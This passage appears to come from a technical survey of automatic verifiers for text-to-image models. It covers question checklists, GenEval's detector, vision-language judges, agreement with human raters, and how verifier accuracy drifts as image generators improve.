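A checklist of requested details doesn't penalize an image that contains all of them plus a lot of clutter. Ban and colleagues' October 2026 system adds a second checklist for unwanted content, with questions such as whether the image is free of objects that the prompt didn't request. The question writer words these so that "yes" always means compliance, which avoids the problem with negation. Because extra detail is often welcome, a language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and only strict prompts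 use the second checklist. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open.

The weights can also be learned from people's choices between images, as AutoRubric-T2I (Ban et al., 2026) does with logistic regression. In the usual form of this regression, each image's score is a weighted sum of its results on the criteria. As in a preference model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two images' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. Fitting the regression means finding the weights that best predict people's actual choices. If good anatomy has a weight of 1.5 and good lighting 0.5, an image with good anatomy and bad lighting scores one point higher than an image with bad anatomy and good lighting, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first image 73% of the time.

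AutoRubric-T2I also penalises the total size of the weights (ℓ1 regularisation), which removes unhelpful criteria by setting their weights to exactly zero. People can read the resulting preference model, but it can still overlook the same flaws as the raters. For example, if raters rarely notice a missing object, the regression will probably give little weight to the criterion that checks for one.

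### Errors in the questions

A bad question can produce a wrong score even if the model answers it correctly. After the filtering step in TIFA, people found only 7 of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs unreasonable, for example because the right answer wasn't among the choices. They checked only questions that had passed the filter, so the result can't reveal a requirement that no question covers.

Cho and colleagues measured omissions by having experts compare the questions for 30 prompts with a human list of atoms. The questions covered every atom on the list, and 92.2% of them matched an atom. A larger automatic check, on 160 prompts, found 96.0% coverage. The experts also rated the form of the questions:

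| Measure on 30 prompts | TIFA | Davidsonian Scene Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test only one thing | 78.5% | 96.5% |
| Questions that don't repeat another | 65.4% | 97.5% |

Some of the remaining mismatches were questions that could not be answered from any image. For example, the language model turned "A group of giraffes are gathered together in their enclosure" into a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

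These prompts were mostly short captions, and comparable figures for the long prompts that people submit to arenas are scarce. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that nobody audited their 182,230 faithfulness questions, but they checked the strict, neutral and open labels on 400 prompts. The language model's labels matched people's on 77.8% of these prompts, and on 89.5% when the only options were strict and not strict. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that people considered strict, so the second checklist would wrongly have been skipped for those.

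*Arena-T2I Hard* tested how much the choice of question writer matters by having GPT-5.4 write a new set of questions. The scores of all 11 image generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The two sets of questions ranked the generators' images less consistently on individual prompts, with an average correlation of 0.67. This correlation is more relevant to training, which compares images one prompt at a time.

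Even a complete list of questions can miss what the user meant. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies figurative prompts, where drawing the named object can be a mistake. If someone asks for "a runner as fast as a cheetah" (an invented example), the question "Is there a cheetah?" rewards an image that shows one. The paper's verifier uses four multiple-choice questions, which people checked in advance. They cover whether the intended subject is visible, whether the image avoids drawing the comparison as an object, whether the scene is plausible, and whether the figurative meaning comes across.

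### Errors in the answers

The vision-language model can also misread the image. Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of their questions and found that the best VQA model of the time answered 84.5% correctly. When that model's answer counted against an image, the image was at fault in more than three quarters of cases. This figure accounts for wrongful rejections but not for image errors that the model missed.

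Cho and colleagues found that how often models agreed with people varied widely by type of question. Their best model, PaLI, matched people's answers on 73.8% of questions overall. The figure was 83.6% for colour, 67.4% for counts and only 13.7% for rendered text, because PaLI answered "yes" to almost any question about wording if the image contained some text. It matched people on only 21.1% of questions about style, but the human answers to these were unreliable. Raters disagreed about whether a painting was "highly detailed", and many couldn't be expected to recognise a particular studio's style.

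Those results date from 2023, and newer models do much better. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, a human annotator labelled 1,810 questions about images from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gemini-3-Flash answered 93.0% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. But most of the correct answers were "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 70%. When the annotator answered "no", the two models still answered "yes" 15% to 19% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B did so about half the time, although it recognised 99% of the details that were present. If its answers were used as a reward, the generator would often be rewarded for details that were missing from the image.

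When questions depend on one another, a wrong answer to one can change the score on others. One test image was supposed to show the Hindu god Vishnu under a peepal tree, a kind of fig. When Gemini-3-Flash received the questions one at a time, it answered that the image showed the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it. When it received all the questions together, it answered that there was no peepal tree, so the dependency rule also failed the questions about the leaves and the sunlight. At least one of the two answers about the tree was wrong, and the disagreement changed the score on three questions.

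## How often do verifiers and human raters agree?

An 83% agreement rate between a verifier and human raters could be poor or nearly as high as possible, depending on how often the raters agree with each other. Two people often disagree about the same image, and how often they disagree varies by task.

### How often people agree with each other

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100,000 human judgments of images from four generators. The 2,000 prompts came in two sets, one drawn from existing collections and one designed to test particular skills. Raters did four tasks, and the table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it also works for many raters and graded answers.

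| Task | What the rater does | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | Judges each part of the prompt | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| Questions | Answers yes-or-no questions about the image | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Overall rating | Scores the image from 1 to 5 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Side by side | Picks the better of two images | 0.45 and 0.49 |

The first three rows give the range across generators and prompt sets, and the last row gives the average for each prompt set. Answers were least consistent in the task of choosing between two images, which supplies the data for preference models.

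Prompts that are hard to judge explain only a small part of the disagreement among raters. A rater who has never heard of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can't tell whether an image shows the right bottle, and people have different ideas of "a futuristic sculpture". But when Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters had mostly agreed in the other three tasks, side-by-side alpha rose to just 0.47 and 0.54.

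The rating task can even reverse which model raters favor. On the prompts from existing collections, raters judged Google's Imagen worse than SDXL, an open-weight generator, both word by word and in overall ratings. Their answers to questions showed no significant difference between the two, but they preferred Imagen when comparing images side by side. Ratings of single images predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time, even on the more reliable prompts. A verifier can therefore match people well on one task and poorly on another.

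People agree more when the question is narrow. In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), five raters judged 1,200 cases, each with a prompt, an image and one requirement for the image. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. A single rater matched the majority of the other four more often, 94.8% of the time, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. When developers compare a verifier with a majority vote, 94.8% is the fairer target.

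### Detectors and pixel programs

In the original 2023 GenEval study, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images. Two generators made 400 images each, and the other 400 were existing pictures retrieved to match the prompts. Five raters recorded the objects in each image, with their number, colour and position, and then scored how well the image matched the prompt. GenEval agreed with the raters 83% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five raters gave the same verdict, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time.

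These figures imply that GenEval agreed with people on only about 63% of the 340 images where raters were not unanimous. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because when raters split three to two, any verdict contradicts at least two of them. GenEval also disagreed with raters on 9% of the unanimous images, which is better evidence of its own errors.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP matches the whole image to the whole prompt. After they tuned CLIPScore's cut-off separately for each category, its agreement with human raters was 80% on all images and 87% on those where the raters were unanimous. The overall gap between the two methods was small, but GenEval's agreement was 22 points higher on counting. CLIPScore was slightly ahead on single objects and colours.

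Some of the 83% agreement is due to chance. On prompts for a single object, almost every image was right, and GenEval's kappa was about zero, so it was no better than chance at picking out the few wrong ones. On colours, GenEval's kappa was 0.45, compared with 0.55 between raters, and on two objects with different colours it was 0.49, compared with 0.65. Comparing 83% with 88% therefore understates how far GenEval was from human performance on the harder prompts.

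Li and colleagues audited their pixel verifier twice. For each image, one rater judged one requirement without seeing the verifier's decision. The later audit used 512 images from two open-weight generators and two models trained with earlier versions of the reward. Li and colleagues froze the verifier before this audit, and it matched 454 of the 508 clear labels (89.4%, kappa 0.78). In the earlier audit, it matched 421 of 452 (93.1%, kappa 0.86), but that audit excluded 76 of its 528 images for lack of a clear label, which probably made the sample easier.

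Li and colleagues then used the labels from the larger audit to adjust the verifier, which raised its agreement on the same images to 481 of 508 (94.7%, kappa 0.89). This isn't an independent test, because they fitted the verifier to those labels. The frozen version's 89.4% is the safer estimate for new images of the same kind. Ghosh and colleagues had also tuned GenEval's cut-offs on human labels, but they fitted them on part of the data and tested them on the rest, where agreement was still about 82%.

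Even a fair audit applies only to images like those in its sample. In one of the benchmark's easier groups of prompts, each with at least five requirements, the adjusted pixel verifier passed 98% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. If it wrongly rejected 5.3% of the requirements that an image met, and its errors were independent, a perfect image with five requirements would pass only 0.947⁵ = 76% of the time. The verifier must therefore reject very few correct shapes when the drawing is clean. The audited images came from weaker generators, whose distorted shapes are harder to classify.

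### Vision-language models as judges

Wang and colleagues compared several vision-language models with the human majority on their 1,200 cases. The majority considered the requirement met in 992 of them, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the majority 82.7% of the time. The error rates in the table are calculated from that total and the published error counts.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
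|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 82.7% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 62% | 16% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 33% | 9% |
| One human rater | 94.8% | 0.78 | – | – |

Gemini's 86% is only about three points better than accepting everything, even though it sounds close to human performance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a widely used open-weight model, did worse than accepting everything.

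In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini accepted about a third of the outputs that people considered wrong and rejected only a tenth of those they considered right, so it would be lenient as a training reward. GPT-5.6 was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues describe Gemini as moderately conservative because it wrongly rejected 95 outputs and wrongly accepted 73, but there were almost five times as many right outputs as wrong ones, so it had far more chances to wrongly reject.

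Wang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate Gemini's verdicts, so that others could run the benchmark without paying for Gemini. The trained model agreed with people less often than Gemini did (83%) but had a higher kappa (0.57). Both figures can be correct only if nearly all its errors were rejections of correct outputs. A developer choosing a verifier by percentage agreement would pick Gemini, although the trained model is stricter and would give a generator fewer wrongly accepted outputs to exploit.

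### Scoring images and ranking generators

A verifier that is unreliable on single images can still rank generators well. Wang and colleagues used the same 1,200 cases to rank ten generators, with 120 cases each. Gemini's ranking correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking. Both had the same three generators at the top, and only FLUX.2-dev moved by more than one place. Even the ranking from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which agreed with people less often than a judge that accepted everything, correlated at 0.90.

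Errors spread evenly across generators change all the scores without changing their order. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted 84% of correct outputs and 62% of incorrect ones. Human raters found that the best generator met 94% of requirements and the worst 61%. If Qwen made errors at the same rates on both, it would give the best generator about 83% and the worst 75%. The gap would shrink from 33 points to 8, but the order would stay the same. The large gap between the best and worst generators also made the ranking fairly easy to get right.

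GenEval had shown the same pattern in 2023. People judged 42% of the retrieved pictures, 57% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 72% of those from IF-XL to be correct. GenEval's scores were 35%, 50% and 61%, which were lower than the human figures but ranked the three sources in the same order.

Good rankings are enough for choosing a generator. But the training loop requires identifying the best of a generator's images for a given prompt, which can't be done from the generator's average score.

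Wiles and colleagues tested automatic scores against all four human tasks and found that comparing two images is also a different skill from scoring one. On the prompts designed to test skills, Davidsonian Scene Graph, which uses a list of yes-or-no questions, had a correlation of 0.45 with people's judgments of single images, while PyramidCLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25. But when people chose between two images, PyramidCLIP predicted their choice 71% of the time and Davidsonian Scene Graph 58%. This is probably because Davidsonian Scene Graph scores each question 0 or 1, so two images with the same number of correct answers tie, even if one is clearly better. PyramidCLIP's continuous score almost always separates them.

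The best verifiers in this comparison were VQAScore and a question-answering verifier developed by Wiles and colleagues, both using Google's Gemini Flash. They predicted between 72% and 79% of people's side-by-side choices, depending on the prompt set. Human ratings of single images predicted about 70%, though on a different selection of prompts. For this task, a verifier may therefore already predict people's choices about as well as those ratings do. When Wiles and colleagues ranked whole generators, CLIP's was the only automatic score that put a worse generator above a better one, although some others missed real differences.

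### Easy and hard comparisons

AUROC is calculated from random pairs of one right and one wrong image, so it depends on how similar the two are. Kamath and colleagues used it to compare question-answering verifiers on GenEval 2. Raters checked each image against a list of its prompt's atoms, and an image counted as right only if every atom was correct. Each image had one rater, because three raters had been unanimous on 91% of a pilot sample of 200. All the verifiers used the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives AUROC as a percentage and uses the geometric-mean form of Soft-TIFA.

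| Verifier | Both sets | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| TIFA | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Over both sets, Soft-TIFA ranked the wrong image first in about 5.5% of pairs and VQAScore in 7.6%, so Soft-TIFA made over a quarter fewer mistakes. Most of this advantage came from images generated from prompts that a language model had expanded, though the verifiers still scored those images against the short originals. When the generator used the original prompts, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points.

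Many of these pairs were probably easy. The eight generators got between 2.5% and 35.8% of prompts entirely right, and the prompts had three to ten atoms. A random correct image is more likely than a random incorrect one to come from a strong generator or a short prompt. A verifier can therefore rank many of these pairs correctly even if it can't tell which of two similar images for the same prompt is correct.

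In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) tested that harder skill. For each prompt, they ordered a set of images by how many mistakes each contained. For "a red cat on a blue chair" (an invented example), the set might include a correct image, one with a green chair, and one with a green chair and no cat. They used a rank correlation to measure whether a verifier's scores fall as the mistakes increase, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how clearly the scores separate one level of error from another.

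TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and other methods based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore. They did particularly poorly on a hard subset of mistakes that generators made on their own. Saxon and colleagues argue that earlier studies made these methods look better than they were by using images that were easy to tell apart and comparing the methods with weak alternatives.

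The vision-language models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show that current verifiers are no better than CLIPScore. But the criticism of the tests still applies. A high AUROC over mixed prompts and generators is weak evidence that a verifier can distinguish the images compared in the training loop, which may differ only in a detail.

### Differences between skills

An average can also hide the kinds of prompt on which a verifier fails. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic scores with existing human ratings of 2,400 images across eight kinds of prompt. For each kind, the table shows the score with the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, next to VQAScore and CLIPScore.

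| Kind of prompt | Best score | Its correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Position on the picture plane | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Position in depth | Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Non-spatial relations | HPS | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
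| Counts | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Six methods came first in at least one category of prompt. DA Score is another question-answering method, while ImageReward and HPS are preference models. VQAScore had the highest average, 0.53, but came first in only two categories. A developer who chose it for that average would get a fairly good check of colour and texture but a poor check of whether one object is behind another.

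Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-answering scores bunched near the maximum, so they barely distinguished good images from better ones. The images came from old generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the exact winners may well be different now. No verifier could have reached a correlation of 1, because raters disagree with each other.

Newer verifiers can raise average agreement with human raters. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained small evaluators on the verdicts of a much larger vision-language model, without any human ratings. Across 11 benchmarks, these evaluators correlated better overall with human judgment than existing ones did. They score image quality as well as faithfulness to the prompt, because verifiers that check only faithfulness can give high scores to distorted images. This may explain some of the disagreement in other studies,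 since a person asked for an overall rating may mark down a malformed giraffe that a counting verifier accepts. To distinguish quality from faithfulness, Kamath and colleagues asked raters separately whether the objects were well formed.

Newer judges still agree with people more on some skills than on others. In Wang and colleagues' sample, Gemini agreed with people on 90% of cases about style and 89% of those about attributes such as colour and material, but only 80% of those about logical reasoning. Human raters also agreed with each other less on logical reasoning (86%) than on style (94%). Across the ten skills, Gemini tended to agree with people less where people agreed less with each other, with a correlation of 0.97.

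Wang and colleagues also sorted all 168 of Gemini's disagreements with the majority by their main cause:

| Cause | Disagreements | Share of the 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or logical combinations | 48 | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous positions, relations or actions | 41 | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 36 | 21.4% |
| Rendering or reading of text | 22 | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 21 | 12.5% |

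These percentages are shares of the disagreements, so the 13.1% for text doesn't mean that Gemini misjudged 13.1% of the text it read. About a third of the disagreements involved borderline evidence or a vague requirement, and in some of those a different five raters might have sided with Gemini. The cases with several conditions are harder to excuse, because an image can meet each condition separately and still fail the combination.

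## Does the agreement last as image models improve?

A verifier's measured agreement with people applies to the generators used in the test. GenEval still uses the detector and cut-offs that its developers set in 2023, but image generators have changed a great deal since. Drift is the loss of agreement between a fixed verifier and people as generators change. It can happen even if nobody trains a generator against the verifier, because new generators produce images unlike those in the original test.

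### The 2025 audit of GenEval

Kamath and colleagues measured GenEval's drift in December 2025. Eight image models, released between 2022 and 2025, each generated one image for each of the 553 GenEval prompts. Six of them also generated images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, because their developers had trained them on prompts rewritten this way. Three raters judged every image, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and a majority vote settled the verdict on each image. The raters were unanimous on 85.1% of the images.

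The table gives the percentage of images for the original prompts that GenEval marked correct and the percentage that people marked correct. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, calculated before rounding.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
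| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human ratings for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for the newest. Among the best generators, people ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it third, behind Bagel, even though people accepted Gemini's images 5.4 points more often than Bagel's.

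The initial agreement between GenEval and human raters is less certain than the table suggests. In the original 2023 study, people judged 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images correct, compared with 42.5% in the table. GenEval's score was seven points below the human score in that study, but two points above it in the table. GenEval also scored IF-XL, the strongest generator in the 2023 study, 11 points below the human score. Some of the gap between GenEval and human raters may therefore have existed from the beginning, and human scores for the same generator can differ by more than ten points between studies.

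### Why GenEval rejects correct images

Most of GenEval's errors on Gemini's images must be false negatives. People found 6.9% of the images wrong, but GenEval rejected 24.6%. Even if GenEval rejected every wrong image, the remaining 17.7 percentage points were correct images, so at least 72% of its rejections were mistakes.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the errors largely to the detector's training photographs. In COCO, a toothbrush is usually in a bathroom or in someone's hand. Bagel followed the prompt "a toothbrush above a bus", but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO often shows birds in the sky. Like the dining table that the detector called a bench, the toothbrush was well drawn but looked unlike the detector's usual examples. Newer generators learn from much more data, some of it synthetic, and their images look less like COCO photographs.

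The position rule probably causes some of the gap too. The raters' instructions accepted an image seen from above as "a couch below a cup", because the couch was lower in the scene. GenEval compares only the positions of the two boxes in the 2D image. The audit gives examples of such mistakes but doesn't count them by cause, so the detector's share of the gap is unknown.

### What the gap concealed

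With the longer prompts, people judged nearly all the images from four of the generators correct:

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 79.6 | 95.3 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 86.1 | 95.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.2 | 94.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 82.1 | 96.7 | 14.6 |

By human judgment, the benchmark had been almost solved since Flux.1-dev came out in August 2024, over a year before the audit. But GenEval's own scores of 80% to 87% still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

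Developers kept competing for the remaining points on GenEval. Kamath and colleagues note that papers usually report gains of two or three points over the previous best model, much less than GenEval's error on any of these four. A gain that small could mean that a generator follows prompts better, or only that it draws objects the detector recognises more easily.

*UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on a method for training image generators, warns that a GenEval score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean the images are wrong. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) treats GenEval as saturated, with scores that have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90.

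### How much of the gap is drift?

A growing gap doesn't prove that the detector makes mistakes more often. If p is the share of images that are really correct, a verifier's score is

score = p × share of right images accepted + (1 − p) × share of wrong images accepted

Suppose a verifier accepts 84% of correct images and 12% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them (invented rates). For a generator with 42.5% of its images correct, the score is 0.425 × 0.84 + 0.575 × 0.12 = 42.6%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. For a generator with 93.1% correct, the score is 79.0%, which is 14 points too low, because there are few wrong images to accept by mistake. Better generators would therefore have produced much of the gap in the audit even if GenEval's error rates had stayed the same.

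The results for the longer prompts show that the error rates varied. People gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini almost the same score, so fixed error rates would have produced almost the same gap for each, but the gaps range from 7.6 to 15.7 points. Age doesn't explain the differences well, since Flux.1-dev, the oldest of the four, has the largest gap and Qwen-Image, released a year later, has the smallest. GenEval's accuracy seems to depend on how a particular generator draws, which its release date indicates only roughly.

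GenEval users could correct a fixed error rate by applying the same adjustment to every score, but errors that differ between generators require new human labels for each generator.

### Question-answering models also age

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't remove the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the Qwen vision-language model on their new benchmark, GenEval 2. They used each one to compute VQAScore, which is based on a single question about the whole prompt, and Soft-TIFA, which is based on a separate question about each atom. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for all the images together.

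| Underlying model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

When AUROC was calculated separately for each generator, VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than its underlying model, but less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. A developer who kept using Qwen2-VL instead of switching to Qwen3-VL would have lost 5.4 points with VQAScore but only 1.5 with Soft-TIFA.

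Kamath and colleagues suggest that a change in image style may affect simple questions about single atoms less than one question about a whole prompt, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may show the same decline over a longer period. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negation, gives indirect support. On 600 images, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.70 when it answered a question about each element and 0.48 when it judged the whole prompt. This shows that separate questions work better for those prompts, but not that their agreement with human raters lasts longer as image models improve.

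The evidence that agreement declines as image models improve is thin. Only three of the eight generators came out after both older Qwen models, and none came out after Qwen3-VL, so the test can't show how well the recommended version of Soft-TIFA will hold up on newer generators. The oldest generators were also easy to score. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only about ten images right, all for prompts with three or four atoms, so prompt length alone was enough to predict most of its failures. Gemini got images right at every prompt length, which makes its images harder for any verifier to score.

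Kamath and colleagues recommend open-weight models as verifiers because companies can change or withdraw closed ones, which makes old results impossible to reproduce. But a verifier that never changes drifts from human judgment as image models improve. Developers who replace it regain some accuracy but can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

### A re-check by GPT-5.5

A more recent test looked directly at the images GenEval rejects. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, describe a system that checks a generated image against a list of requirements, then edits or redraws it if a check fails. GenEval rejected 227 of its final images. GPT-5.5 re-checked all of them and judged 190 (83.7%) to be correct:

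| Kind of prompt | Rejected by GenEval | Correct according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects with different colours | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

In several cases GenEval had not found an object, such as a stop sign, a carrot or a baseball bat. If GPT-5.5 was right about these images, and GenEval was right about the ones it accepted, the system's score should have been about 98% instead of 90%.

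GPT-5.5 did the re-check without human labels, and such models can be lenient. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6, a later model, accepted 33% of wrong outputs and rejected 9% of right ones. If GPT-5.5 made errors at those rates here, about 87% of the rejected images would really have been correct, so leniency alone wouldn't overturn the result. But those rates come from different prompts and may not apply.

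GPT-5.5 saw only rejected images, so the 83.7% is also not GenEval's false negative rate. The figure doesn't apply to generators in general either, because the system had already tried to repair or replace images that failed its own checks. The images GenEval rejected were therefore more likely than usual to be correct. Still, the result fits the human audit, in which at least 72% of GenEval's rejections of Gemini's images were mistakes.

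### Errors in the other direction

Newer generators don't always make a verifier too strict. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested counting on 2,280 images from two recent generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. The prompts asked for a number of whole objects, such as chairs, or of parts, such as dresser drawers. Members of the research team provided the human labels.

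A detector trained on COCO again gave scores that were too low, this time by 13.6 points on a larger set of Qwen-Image-2512's pictures of phones, chairs and traffic lights. Choosing the best confidence cut-off for each kind of object reduced the gap to 3.1 points and raised kappa from 0.29 to 0.52. The detector had therefore found many of the objects it appeared to miss, but with too little confidence to count them. This is a best case, because Li, Wang and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the improvement.

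The vision-language models erred differently, by scoring FLUX.2-dev too high. People scored Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points higher than FLUX.2-dev, and all 20 combinations of model and instructions shrank this gap, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. People also scored a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points higher than FLUX.2-dev, but all four versions of the verifier in that test scored FLUX.2-dev higher.

Traffic lights caused much of the disagreement. FLUX.2-dev often put several signal heads on one pole, and the raters' rules failed these images because the number of traffic lights was unclear. Only about 16% of its traffic-light images were countable under those rules. Many verifiers counted the lights anyway and passed the image if the total matched, which raised some scores by more than 70 points. Excluding traffic lights changes the order of Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev for both raters and verifiers, so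 the reversal is a warning about one unusual tendency of FLUX.2-dev, which an audit of earlier generators might not have revealed.

Better generators can also make checking easier. *GenOlympiad* marks the relevant objects in an image with boxes or lines before scoring them, and excludes the task if it can't place the marks correctly. Across 25 generators and system set-ups, stronger ones had fewer of these failures, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between failure rate and score. Hu, Bell and Zheng suggest that stronger generators draw objects that are easier to locate. A verifier can locate an object and still misjudge it, but one that can exclude tasks at least makes some of its difficulties visible. GenEval, by contrast, counted a toothbrush it failed to detect as the generator's mistake.

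### Is GenEval 2 still accurate?

GenEval 2 does not seem to have had a large human audit since its release in December 2025, though the original data already gave reasons for one. The geometric-mean form of Soft-TIFA scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 2.7 points higher than people did, but Gemini 13.6 points higher. On verbs such as "chasing", the verifier was too strict, giving Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%. Because of this error, it will reject more correct images as generators get better at drawing actions.

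The choice of judge model also has a large effect on the score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used two vision-language models to judge images generated from GenEval 2 prompts. The image generator Qwen-Image-2512 scored 33.9 when judged by Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.4 when judged by InternVL3.5-38B. The difference was similar for two other generators, so both judges ranked the three in the same order. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

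Scores on GenEval 2 are rising quickly. Mun and colleagues raised a generator's Soft-TIFA score from 34.2% to 71.5% by checking and redrawing its images. Their human raters compared images from a different benchmark, so it is unclear how many of the GenEval 2 images people would accept.

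## Which requirements can be checked mechanically, and which cannot?

A better detector helps only when the requirement is clear but hard to measure. For example, a newer detector may recognise the toothbrush that GenEval's detector labelled a bird. But no detector can tell whether a dog is large enough to match the prompt "a large dog", because the prompt doesn't specify a size and people would disagree about what counts as large.

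A requirement suits a mechanical check when four conditions hold:

- The prompt fixes what counts as right.
- The evidence is in the output.
- People agree on the boundary between right and wrong.
- An instrument can measure the property on the images that generators now produce.

These conditions are a way of organising the evidence, not an established standard, and each can be partly met. Each failure has its own remedy. A developer can reword a vague prompt, look at many images when one doesn't show enough, write a rule for a blurred boundary, or build a better instrument. But a written rule won't help much when people disagree because their values differ.

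The table lists common requirements, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Requirement | Usual check | Main weakness | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Text reader and string comparison | Often ignores extra words | The wording, and the penalty for an error |
| Counts | Detector or question-answering model | Merged or unfamiliar objects | A rule for what counts as one object |
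| Colours | Hue ranges or CLIP | Shading and coloured light | Boundaries between colour names |
| Position | Arithmetic on boxes, or a model | Unusual viewpoints | The viewpoint and the margin |
| Size | Ratio of two measured sizes | No stable meaning for "large" alone | The ratio that counts as "larger" |
| Actions | Question-answering model | Too strict | Verdicts on ambiguous poses |
| Anatomy | Model trained on labelled images | Confuses unusual poses with deformities | Labels for malformed bodies |
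| Style | Classifier, or comparison with a reference image | Many prompts name no style | Examples of each style |
| Beauty | Preference model | Reflects one group's taste | The taste itself |
| Cultural fit | Vision-language model as judge | Misses unstated expectations | Local knowledge |
| Harm and offence | Model judge with a written policy | One verdict hides real differences | A decision about whose judgment counts |

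### Text, counts and colours

A sign that should read "OPEN DAILY" meets all four conditions. The prompt gives the words, the letters are visible, people agree on the spelling, and text readers are good at this task. Even so, someone has to decide how much a mistake should cost. For one of their generators, Ban and colleagues first extract the requested wording from the prompt. A vision-language model then transcribes the image without seeing the prompt, so the expected words can't influence what it reads. Each piece of text earns

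text reward = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

If the sign reads "OPEN DALY", there is no exact match, and the image contains one of the two words. With a similarity of 0.9, the reward is 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37. The formula in *Flow-GRPO* gives the same sign 0.9. The two formulas differ only in how much they penalize a missing letter.

Counting requires agreement about what one object is. FLUX.2-dev drew traffic lights with several signal heads on one pole, so the number of traffic lights was unclear even though every part was visible.

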